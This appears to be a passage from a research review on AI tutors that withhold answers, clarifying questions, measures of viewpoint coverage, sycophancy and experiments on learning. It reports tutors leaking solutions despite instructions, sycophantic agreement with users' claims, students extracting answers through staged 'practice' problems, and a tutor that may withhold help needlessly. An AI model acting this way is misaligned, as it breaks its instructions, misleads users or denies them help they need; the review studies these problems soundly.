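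Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then tested their tutors and several other models on 500 new problems, using a different judging model to check for leaked solutions.

| Tutor | Rise in student model's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained only to pass the checks | 7.6 | 3.4% |
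| Same model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nine out of ten conversations, despite instructions not to. With the penalty set at λ = 0.75, it leaked the solution about a third as often as before training, and the student model's gain more than doubled. The trade-off isn't perfectly smooth, since a tutor with λ = 1 leaked more often (18.4%) than the one with λ = 0.75.

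A version of SocraticLM built on a mathematics model revealed the solution more often than the untrained Qwen model, so learning to imitate Socratic conversations does not guarantee that a tutor will withhold the solution. LearnLM almost never revealed it, but the student model barely improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when a student needs direct help.

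The first part of the reward measures assisted performance. The student model retries the same problem while it can still see the conversation, so it can copy any answer the tutor has given. The penalty is meant to stop the tutor from earning reward by giving answers away. But the penalty builds in the assumption that withholding answers is better for students, so the training cannot test whether that is true. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test of transfer would measure learning properly.

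### Why ordinary preference training works against questions

Most assistants go through *preference training*, in which people or other models compare possible replies and the assistant learns to produce the kind they choose. The comparison usually covers only the next reply. Suppose a user asks whether to repay a loan early. One reply recommends repaying it, and another asks whether the lender charges a fee. The question may lead to better advice, but the rater has to compare it with a complete answer without seeing that advice. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is why models often guess what a user means.

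The 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues supports this explanation. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated preferences, they found questions in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it as they had tested GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning it on example answers had no clear effect on whether it asked questions at the same points as people did. Preference training then steadily reduced that agreement, and the share of messages with a follow-up question fell from 20% to 16%. They saw similar declines in models trained on real people's preferences.

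In online English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as human teachers, in roughly 12% of messages. But it checked what a student meant in only 0.6% of messages, compared with 3.8% for the teachers.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real users' conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They found that users clarified things in 6% of messages, compared with 2% for the assistants. The assistants' rate may not be unusually low, however, because in a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of messages.

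Other differences are more informative, although the tasks varied between the sets. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to an AI and 3% of those to a person.

### Scoring what happens after the question

One way to keep raters from judging a question before anyone has answered it is to let the conversation continue and judge the result. Zhang and colleagues did this for factual questions with several possible meanings. For example, an American and a European who ask about "football" may mean different sports. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for both. The researchers simulated users with different meanings in mind and ranked each reply by how many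 users got the answer they wanted. They ranked direct answers higher in ties to discourage needless questions.

They tested the method on 1,960 questions using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its own answers that are right. With Llama 3 as the base model, direct answers scored 24.8. A model trained to ask first scored 30.9 after ordinary preference training, and 36.5 when the preferences took the next exchange into account. The two other base models improved by about the same amount.

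These models asked a question every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained one that could choose whether to ask. That model, built on Llama 2, was little better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions, matching human labels 53.7% of the time compared with 52.1% for random choice. It was better at predicting when its own direct answer would be correct.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each possible reply, they simulate several ways the conversation might continue and calculate

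reward = average over continuations of (success at the task − penalty for length + rating for engagement)

In CollabLLM's training, a reply can earn a high reward without containing an answer, as long as it leads to a good one later. On difficult math problems with simulated users, the base model reached the right answer in 11.0% of conversations, the same model instructed to ask questions in 12.5%, and the best CollabLLM version in 16.5%.

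Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those with CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those with the base model and rated the experience higher. Those with the assistant that had only been told to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it asked the same things "over and over".

The training also made CollabLLM ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On another set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the base model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

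These methods train assistants to ask clarifying questions, which would not necessarily make them good tutors. If a student asks for the interest on a loan, an assistant can finish the task in one message by calculating it. A tutor who takes six messages to help the student work out the same figure does equally well at the task but receives a larger penalty for length. CollabLLM's reward would therefore favour giving the answer, unless the engagement rating offset that penalty. A reward for teaching would have to include a measure of what the student can do afterwards.

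### How often tutors still give the answer away

In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) fine-tuned a small model as a tutor, using 1,213 synthetic conversations about finding errors in code. They then compared it with GPT-4o on 53 new programs and three types of simulated student. GPT-4o revealed the solution too early in 33% of conversations, compared with 13% for the fine-tuned tutor. The fine-tuned tutor also asked better questions, according to a judging model, but its statements were less accurate and its conversations averaged 8.0 rounds, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4o.

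The tutor was weakest at planning. It is supposed to begin by listing what the student needs to understand and fix, but 41 of its 52 usable plans contained a technical error. Kopytskyi and colleagues therefore gave this one plans from GPT-4o when they compared the quality of the two tutors' messages. A tutor with a faulty plan could ask questions that lead a student to the wrong fix.

GPT-4o leaked in about a third of conversations both here and in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' mathematics test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Leak rates also depend on what counts as a leak. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts revealing a decisive calculation, or narrowing the problem so much that the student no longer works out the key step. By that definition, asking Julie's reader for 12 times 2 could be a leak,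 even though the question does not contain the answer. The same question could be appropriate if the teacher had decided to show a worked solution.

Students can also try to get the answer out of an AI tutor. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) reports tests with simulated students who do this, for instance by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Tutors did not consistently leak more or less on harder problems. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) covers attempts spread over several sessions. A student whose tutor refuses to solve a problem about a $10,000 loan at 6% could ask for a full solution to a "practice" problem about $8,000 at 5%, and then copy the method. The paper proposes keeping a record of what the tutor has revealed to each student, which sharply reduced such leaks.

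But blocking every such request could be a mistake. Students who explain worked examples to themselves learn well from them, so a beginner who asks for one may be making a sensible choice. A low leak rate shows that a tutor follows its rule about withholding answers, but following the rule is useful only when it suits the student.

Broader tests measure whether a tutor's messages resemble good teaching. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, a 2025 comparison by Google, educators compared pairs of tutors and chose the better one. One complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". MathTutorBench, another 2025 test, includes tasks where a scoring model compares a tutor's messages with those of human teachers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training, with λ = 1.25, raised their tutor's win rate at guiding students through a problem from 37% to 57%. The tutor's messages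 became more like a teacher's, but it successfully corrected only 5% of students' mistakes, against 4% before training, and got slightly worse at locating them.

### What simulated students can show about real ones

Simulated students are well suited to testing a tutor's behaviour. Researchers can give two tutors the same confused student, repeat the conversation hundreds of times and count how often each tutor gives in, before exposing any real student to a tutor that makes mistakes.

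Simulated students give a tutor varied practice, but they are much less suited to measuring learning. In the conversations that Kopytskyi and colleagues used for training, the model playing the student had the correct program in front of it and had to pretend not to understand. A random draw decided whether its next message would be correct, mistaken, confused or off the subject. The most receptive type of student had a 40% chance of being correct on each turn after the first, whatever the tutor had just asked. Because better questions did not make a correct reply more likely, a student's progress does not measure the quality of the teaching.

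Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' student model responds to the tutor, and better hints can make it more successful, but it differs from a person in ways that matter for questioning. It can reread the whole conversation at every step, so six questions in a row don't strain its memory as they might a beginner's. It doesn't get bored, give up or open another chatbot. It also doesn't learn anything lasting, because the researchers train only the tutor. They used just one student model, Llama, so the tutor may have learned what works on that model in particular.

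CollabLLM offers some evidence that training on simulated people can carry over to real ones, since its real users finished faster. But a simulated user who wants a document needs only a goal, which a language model can easily supply, whereas a simulated student needs believable gaps in knowledge that close only when the teaching is good.

Researchers could check this by having several tutors teach both simulated and real students, then seeing whether the tutors that did best in simulation also led real students to the highest scores on a later test without AI. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method with real students, and Kopytskyi and colleagues warn that real learners may behave differently from their synthetic ones.

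## How assistants are prompted and trained to present several viewpoints

Ordinary training discourages assistants from asking questions, but not from combining several ideas in one answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Someone who repeats a question to the original model gets various answers, while the assistant tends to give one longer answer that combines several of them. Developers who want answers with several viewpoints can therefore build on this tendency. Their harder task is deciding which positions to include, and when a question has a single answer that the assistant should simply give.

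### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, and its October 2025 version asks for different replies to different kinds of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should answer based on the evidence. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. But if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. Where several views are significant, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

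On factual questions, OpenAI tells the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, even when other positions are more widely accepted. On moral questions, it is less clear what would count as evidence, so a position's popularity probably matters more.

OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality". An assistant should say yes when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It should also say yes when asked whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, without adding an unrequested discussion of the nation's history. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document again in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Such premises are common. If a user asks why a supplement prevents colds, an assistant that lists several possible reasons looks balanced but has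 accepted that the supplement works.

OpenAI says it wants this balance because forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, so it counts leaving out viewpoints as a way of steering the user. But balance is only the default. A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can usually instruct the model to argue one side of an issue, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction.

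In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to volunteer its political opinions, like most professionals who deal with the public, to use neutral terms, and to give the best case for most viewpoints on request. They connect this to users' thinking more directly than OpenAI does. They want AI to help people be "smarter and saner", and they accept that people will depend on it for information, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as people's trust changes with its reliability. Experiments can test whether balanced answers help readers think better.

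Models follow these rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts written to probe developers' published rules, and used other models as judges. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The models and the rules have changed since then.

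### Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *Overton pluralistic* if it covers every reasonable position on a question. They distinguish this from two other aims, neither of which puts several positions in front of the same reader at once. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these two with a question about car-free streets. A *steerable* model reasons from whatever priority the user names, such as access for people with limited mobility. A *distributional* model, when asked the question many times, favours each option as often as the public does, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

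Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a measure called the OvertonScore. For a model *M* and a question *x* whose reasonable answers form the set *W*(*x*),

coverage(*M*, *x*) = number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that the model's answer represents ÷ number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*)

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions, so it runs from 0 to 1.

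To find out which viewpoints exist, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant responded to three of 60 questions. They wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as representing a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

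This method produced six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. If an answer represents only the 61% of participants who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5% with a mixed position, it covers two of the six viewpoints and scores 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by the size of its group, which gives the same answer 0.66.

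| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that represents one viewpoint (the largest, in the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All viewpoints that at least one of the eight models represents | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The score of 0.17 for a single viewpoint implies roughly six viewpoints per question, so the average model represented a little over two. All eight models together still missed almost a third of the viewpoints. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

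On the weighted scores, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have beaten every model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be because ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. People may also give lower ratings to an answer that presents their view alongside ones they reject. In that case, some answers would score lower because of the balance the measure is supposed to detect.

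A model that covers more viewpoints doesn't necessarily seem more neutral. An earlier study had asked people how politically slanted seven of the same models seemed on 15 of the same questions. The models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a vague, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people believe.

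Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. Its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But to make these predictions, the researchers gave Gemini each participant's written view and some of their ratings of other answers to the same question. The method can therefore save work when a new model answers old questions, but people must still write views and rate answers for each new question.

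Participants rated whether they could find their own view in an answer, so an answer could get the maximum score of 1 even if every participant read only the part they agreed with. The benefit Mill hoped for comes from reading the other views, and the study did not test whether participants understood those views better or judged the question differently afterwards.

### Instructions and panels of models

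The simplest way to get an assistant to present several viewpoints is to prompt it to. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) told GPT 5.4 to write one short paragraph from each side and finish with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. They tested whether people on both sides would approve of the answers, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 American political issues. The questions ranged from neutral to heated. They defined the two sides of each issue using one common survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal.

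This format suits the issues the researchers chose, which are disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon. They left out questions like whether the climate is changing, where the same instruction would create false balance by giving denial a paragraph of equal length. Two paragraphs may also be too few. The gun control question had six viewpoints, and a case for each side could easily leave out people with a mixed position.

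Developers can instead combine several models. In Modular Pluralism, smaller models that each represent a community contribute to a larger model, which produces the final answer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the result still depends on which communities are included, since no method of combining the contributions can add the views of a group that was left out.

The results also depend on how finely a developer divides the groups. Suppose three equally weighted models discuss car-free streets, representing broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. Broad expansion has a third of the total weight. If the developer replaces its model with two, one representing cyclists who support it and one representing parents who do, its share rises to half, even though public opinion hasn't changed. Weighting groups by population would avoid this, but a small minority might then get only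 a single sentence.

A cheaper version has one model play all the groups. The model may produce stereotypes, because a label such as "rural voter" can prompt an exaggerated version of what such people think. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking the replies against what members of each group have said, and including questions on which groups mostly agree. If the model produces false disagreement on those questions, it is probably relying on stereotypes.

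### Training for balance

Developers also train models to give balanced answers without being asked. Anthropic (2023) compiled a list of training principles from public input, and one of them is to choose the response with the most balanced and objective information "that reflects all sides of a situation". In this kind of preference training, another model picks the reply that better fits a principle. The principle about balance has no exception for questions where one side is wrong, although others on the list favour replies that are accurate and grounded in facts.

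Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained Claude to match written character traits. One is to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible" and avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Anthropic leaves it to the model's judgement which issues these are.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach, aiming to reward a model for the range of perspectives in its answers. Such a reward could favor longer answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses a version of the coverage measure to score statements meant to bridge groups of lawmakers, warns that longer texts could inflate the score. Stray and colleagues similarly object that the OvertonScore improves with every perspective an answer adds, even though a longer answer is harder to read and one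 group's view may put another group off.

Wu and Bodhwani's remedy is to pair coverage with a second measure, *validity*:

validity = number of viewpoints in the answer that people support ÷ number of viewpoints in the answer

Suppose people in a city hold three positions on car-free streets. An answer that gives all three and adds three that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. An answer with two of the real positions and nothing else has a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 1. A model rewarded for both measures would not raise its reward by adding invented positions. It could still raise its reward by stating one position twice in different words, unless the scoring removes duplicates.

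### How the user's wording changes the answer

An assistant may present several viewpoints to someone who asks a neutral question but leave some out for someone who has already taken a side. This is one effect of *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split people's replies to questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs, so users who already hold a view may see fewer arguments against it.

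The wording of a user's message alone can make a large difference to how sycophantic the answer is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each question as ten different claims. The claims varied in how certain the user sounded, whether they were in the first or third person, and whether they affirmed or denied the point. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the questions and claims, and two other models graded the answers for sycophancy.

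The models showed almost no sycophancy when responding to questions. Their responses to claims scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. They agreed more with claims phrased as "I am convinced" than with those phrased as "I believe", and least with plain statements. They also agreed more with claims in the first person than with the same claims written about "the user". GPT-4o was clearly more sycophantic than the two newer models.

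UK AISI then tried having a model turn the user's claim into a question before answering it. If a user wrote "I'm convinced I should put all my savings into shares", the model would rewrite this as "Should this person put all their savings into shares?" and answer that question instead. This worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. Users don't have to do anything differently, and a developer can add the rewriting step with one line of instructions.

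The researchers tested single messages that they had generated, on matters without a clear factual answer, so the results may not hold in long conversations or for factual claims. The results are also about questions that users ask, so they don't show whether an assistant should ask questions. The graders scored how sycophantic the answers were, so rewriting the claims may not have led to answers with more viewpoints.

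The sources an assistant reads can also affect which side it favours. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to pick a side on 107 contested issues, with and without arguments from a website that collects the cases for and against. Without the arguments, the models picked the same side at least 95% of the time in 39% of model-issue pairs. Arguments for one side often changed a model's choice, and an authoritative source could easily do so. Picking a side differs from writing a balanced answer, but the results suggest that an otherwise balanced assistant may become less so if it searches the web first and most of the articles it finds favour one side.

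### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's 2025 evaluation gives a model pairs of requests for the same kind of task, written from opposite political positions, and another model compares the replies. For example, essays for and against a carbon tax should be equally thorough and well argued.

A model can be even-handed in this sense while showing each user only one side, for example by writing an excellent one-sided essay for each of the two users. Anthropic separately scores whether a reply acknowledges opposing arguments, which is closer to what a reader needs in order to weigh them.

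Stray and colleagues criticise this evaluation along with Meta's from 2025 and OpenAI's from 2026. All three place answers on a single American scale from liberal to conservative, although someone's position on a particular issue may not match their party's. None includes people's judgements of the answers or careful definitions of terms such as "balance" and "bias". A developer could therefore report a high score for an answer that many people on one side would consider unfair. Stray and colleagues instead ask people whether they approve of an answer, but someone can approve of an answer without reasoning any better after reading it.

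### Why covering more views does not make an answer accurate

An answer can represent every viewpoint and still get the facts wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. Under that definition, a popular error can count as reasonable, so an answer would earn credit for repeating a group's mistaken belief.

Their main protection was to choose questions that depend on values and that nobody could settle by looking up a fact. This removes the worst cases, such as the shape of the Earth. But people's positions on value questions often contain factual claims. The largest group on gun control wants stricter laws "to reduce violence", which assumes that stricter laws do reduce it. Someone could share that group's values but reject its conclusion because they read the evidence differently.

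Wu and Bodhwani's validity measure does not solve this, because it also depends on whether people support a view or consider it defensible. Including subject experts among the people who judge defensibility could help, though experts have no special authority over the parts of a question that concern values.

Sorensen and colleagues' advice to state how much support each position has goes further, as long as "support" means evidence rather than the number of people who agree. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of the spec's first version, objected to the spec's "bothsidesism" and proposed separating factual claims from value judgements. If asked about a carbon tax, an assistant could first state the settled fact that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. It could then give the range of estimates for how much a tax of a given size would cut emissions, and say how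 uncertain they are. Finally, it could set out the positions on who should bear the cost. A fair test of the answer would check the first two parts for accuracy and the last for coverage of the positions.

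## Controlled experiments on learning from a questioning assistant

Experiments with people are needed to test whether they learn more when a tutor holds back the answer, since simulated students can show only whether the tutor does so. The results so far are mixed. The best evidence for questioning comes from a November 2026 experiment in which adults learned slightly more when an AI tutor questioned them about their mistakes than when they read explanations, though they also spent nearly twice as long practising. The other experiments are smaller, and their results range from clear gains for questioning to a clear loss.

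### Four kinds of feedback on the same mistakes

Asher and colleagues first screened participants with a math problem. A farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, and the river side needs no fence. Participants were asked what equation links the two dimensions, *x* and *y* (one correct answer is *x* + 2*y* = 200). Those who answered correctly were paid a dollar and left the study. The final sample was 400 American adults who had answered incorrectly.

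They then tried three practice problems, each with a new complication (a gate, internal fences, or materials at different prices). Everyone had to sketch the fence and write an equation before getting any help. The type of help was randomly assigned. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a prewritten explanation and a diagram. A third saw all of this and, if they made a mistake, two or three sentences about it from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

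The fourth group chatted with the same model, which had instructions to withhold the answer and ask questions that led towards it. If someone still had no correct equation after six replies, the model gave the answer and explained it. A separate program checked the equations, so the model did not have to judge whether they were right.

In the gate problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. One participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without the gate, and the participant answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked how the gate changed that, the participant again left out a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate filled the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. That last question nearly gave the answer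 away, but the participant still had to turn it into an equation.

People in this group made 206 mistakes and corrected 131 of them (64%) with the tutor's help. All four groups took a test without help right after practice and a short questionnaire. Three of the five questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. Another had a missing side, like the river problem, and the last combined missing sides, a gate and different prices.

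| Feedback after each attempt | Harder versions of practised problems | Missing side | Combined problem | Practice time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| General and personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

The tutored group scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two explanation groups on the harder versions of practised problems (0.24 SD, p = 0.048). The groups did not differ detectably on the other two questions.

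This result contradicted Asher and colleagues' prediction, so they were not looking for it. They had also expected explanations to work better than the correct answer alone, but found no reliable difference. This fits poorly with the view that beginners need an explanation before they face questions, although the tutor's small steps also gave learners plenty of guidance.

The tutored group also found practice less frustrating than the explanation groups did, by 0.39 SD, and less draining and effortful, by 0.38 SD. The second difference was largest among people with the lowest scores on the screening question. The tutored group felt the session had prepared them better, by 0.52 SD, which was more than twice their actual advantage on the practised problems. Similarly, people who received explanations rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did, but they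 did not reliably score higher.

### What the extra six minutes might have bought

An effect of 0.24 SD would be useful, but the data are compatible with effects from almost zero to about 0.48 SD. Asher and colleagues also compared the groups on three test scores. If questioning had no effect on any of them, and the scores were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The scores are correlated, so the true chance is somewhat lower.

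The tutor's lead also depends on the comparison. The personalised explanations did slightly worse than the general ones, which lowers the average the tutor was compared with. Against the general explanation alone, the tutor's lead is 6 points, a gap that chance could easily produce between groups of 100. A developer who already has good written explanations would care most about this smaller gap.

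Nobody knows how long the advantage lasted, because the test came right after the session. It may have faded within days, or it may have grown, as the benefit of recall did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment.

The most serious objection is that the tutored group practised for longer, 13.3 minutes compared with about 7 for the explanation groups. Its advantage was 9 points, or about 1.4 points for each of the 6.2 extra minutes. The explanation groups spent around 2.3 minutes on each problem, so they could have done two or three more in that time, and would have caught up if each extra problem raised their scores by about 3.4 points.

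On the missing-side question, the group with general explanations rose from 14% at screening to 64% after three problems, a gain of about 17 points per problem. This overstates the effect of practice, because the experiment admitted only people who had just got such a question wrong, and some of them would have done better on a second try anyway. The first few problems also tend to teach the most. But later problems would need to be only a fifth as effective as these three to match the tutor, which may not be much to ask.

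Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group with equal practice time. They predict that the tutor would still do better among people with large gaps in their knowledge, who may find explanations overwhelming. Their data neither support this prediction nor rule it out. Starting scores made no detectable difference to how much the tutor helped on the test, but nearly everyone started low.

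In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) held time constant by giving 92 adults exactly 60 minutes to practise calculus. One group only solved problems. Another chose an explanation from a menu after each correct answer, and a third wrote an explanation and received feedback on it from a language model. The group that wrote explanations completed substantially fewer problems, but the groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

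The third group, which had spent an hour practising written explanations, did outperform the group that only solved problems in one respect. On test problems that left out a fact needed to solve them, its explanations scored 11.9 points higher out of 100, though its members were not significantly more likely to choose the right answer. Part of the gain may come from their familiarity with writing explanations. More than half of the eligible people dropped out of this experiment, though at similar rates in each group.

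Chen and colleagues also point to two earlier experiments in which the benefit of self-explanation disappeared once the comparison group spent the same amount of time solving more problems. Together, these results suggest that giving both groups equal time would shrink the fence tutor's advantage, perhaps to nothing. There is less reason to expect the tutor to do worse than extra practice, since the calculus learners solved fewer problems but scored no worse on the test.

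*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, that also gave both groups equal time. Graduate students in a robotics course were randomly assigned one of two GPT-5 tutors, which they used in three 75-minute programming sessions. One tutor replied to requests with open-ended questions. The other gave answers, but if a request was vague or merely asked for a solution, the student had to improve it first.

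In the first session, students with the questioning tutor did worse on the programming tasks by 0.8 SD. The gap was gone by the second session, so they may have needed time to get used to the tutor. The tests after the first two sessions showed no difference in learning. In the third session, the questioning group improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group but had started 0.52 SD behind, so it finished about 0.2 SD ahead. People who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, which probably explains some of this gain.

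Brender and colleagues also analysed only the 66 students who came to the third session, so the comparison would leave out any students whom either tutor had put off. In the course project that followed, 52 students used a chatbot without restrictions, and those who had practised with the questioning tutor were more likely to ask the chatbot for help understanding the material. Practice with a questioning tutor may therefore improve how students use ordinary assistants later, a benefit that a robotics test would not measure.

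### More conversation without higher scores

In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi randomly assigned 122 pupils aged 14 to 18 to work on school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot or one that gave direct answers. The pupils came from two schools, which EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025) places in Brussels and Seville. The Socratic chatbot led to longer and richer conversations but not to significantly higher test scores, and more pupils found it unhelpful.

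Pupils in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations once they no longer had the AI. In a separate task, they guessed the value of the coins in a jar with the help of an AI's estimate, and those who also saw its step-by-step reasoning guessed more accurately. This gain came from an explanation and was measured while pupils had the AI's help, so it provides little evidence about questioning, but it shows how easily an assistant can improve a pupil's immediate answer without producing much lasting learning.

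This experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the one Asher and colleagues found, so it does not contradict their result. With about 61 pupils in each group, a true advantage of 0.24 SD would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The lower ratings are harder to reconcile, because many pupils found the Socratic chatbot unhelpful, while the adults with the fence tutor were less frustrated than the others.

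An experiment at MIT found clear evidence against questioning. In *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes had 50 people watch a video about nuclear safety procedures and then practise with one of three systems: an unrestricted chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints but never the final answer, or a program that adjusted its difficulty using a headband that measured brain activity. On an immediate test, mostly of facts, people with the unrestricted chatbot improved more than either of the other groups, by over 0.8 SD.

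Most of them had just asked for the answers. People with the hint-giving chatbot tried to reason at first, then gradually stopped engaging. Clin Deffarges and colleagues attribute the result to the test being immediate and do not regard it as evidence of deeper learning. They may be right, but only a later test could confirm it, and people who had stopped engaging with the hints may have had little to remember.

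The subject matter may explain more. Someone who knows what a rectangle is can work out how a gate changes the length of a fence. A newcomer cannot work out the steps of a nuclear safety procedure, because many of them depend on facts the person has to be told. Questions about such material test knowledge the learner does not yet have.

### Arguments, languages and research questions

Three further studies look at skills closer to everyday reasoning, and two of them report gains. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* describes a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders. One group learned through argument-driven inquiry, in which pupils investigate a question and defend their conclusions with evidence. A second group used the same method with ChatGPT's study mode, and a third was the control. The pupils with study mode improved more than both other groups in scientific argument and critical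 thinking, and reported more confidence and engagement. Their ability to plan and monitor their own learning did not improve significantly more than the other groups'.

No group used the inquiry method with ordinary ChatGPT, so the extra gain could come from study mode's questions, its explanations, or just having an AI to discuss the science with. The trial is encouraging for teachers who are considering adding study mode to this kind of lesson, but it does not show whether pupils who already use ChatGPT would benefit from switching study mode on.

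*AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (Namaziandost and Feng Teng, 2026) compared a Socratic chatbot with an ordinary chatbot and no AI among 90 men and boys learning English at language institutes in Iran. The Socratic group improved more than the other two groups in critical thinking, argument and beliefs about the nature of knowledge. Access to AI alone cannot explain this, since the ordinary chatbot group also had it.

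It is less clear how random the assignment to groups was. Namaziandost and Feng Teng report random assignment, but they also call their study quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned at random. If they assigned existing classes rather than individual learners, differences between teachers could account for some of the gains.

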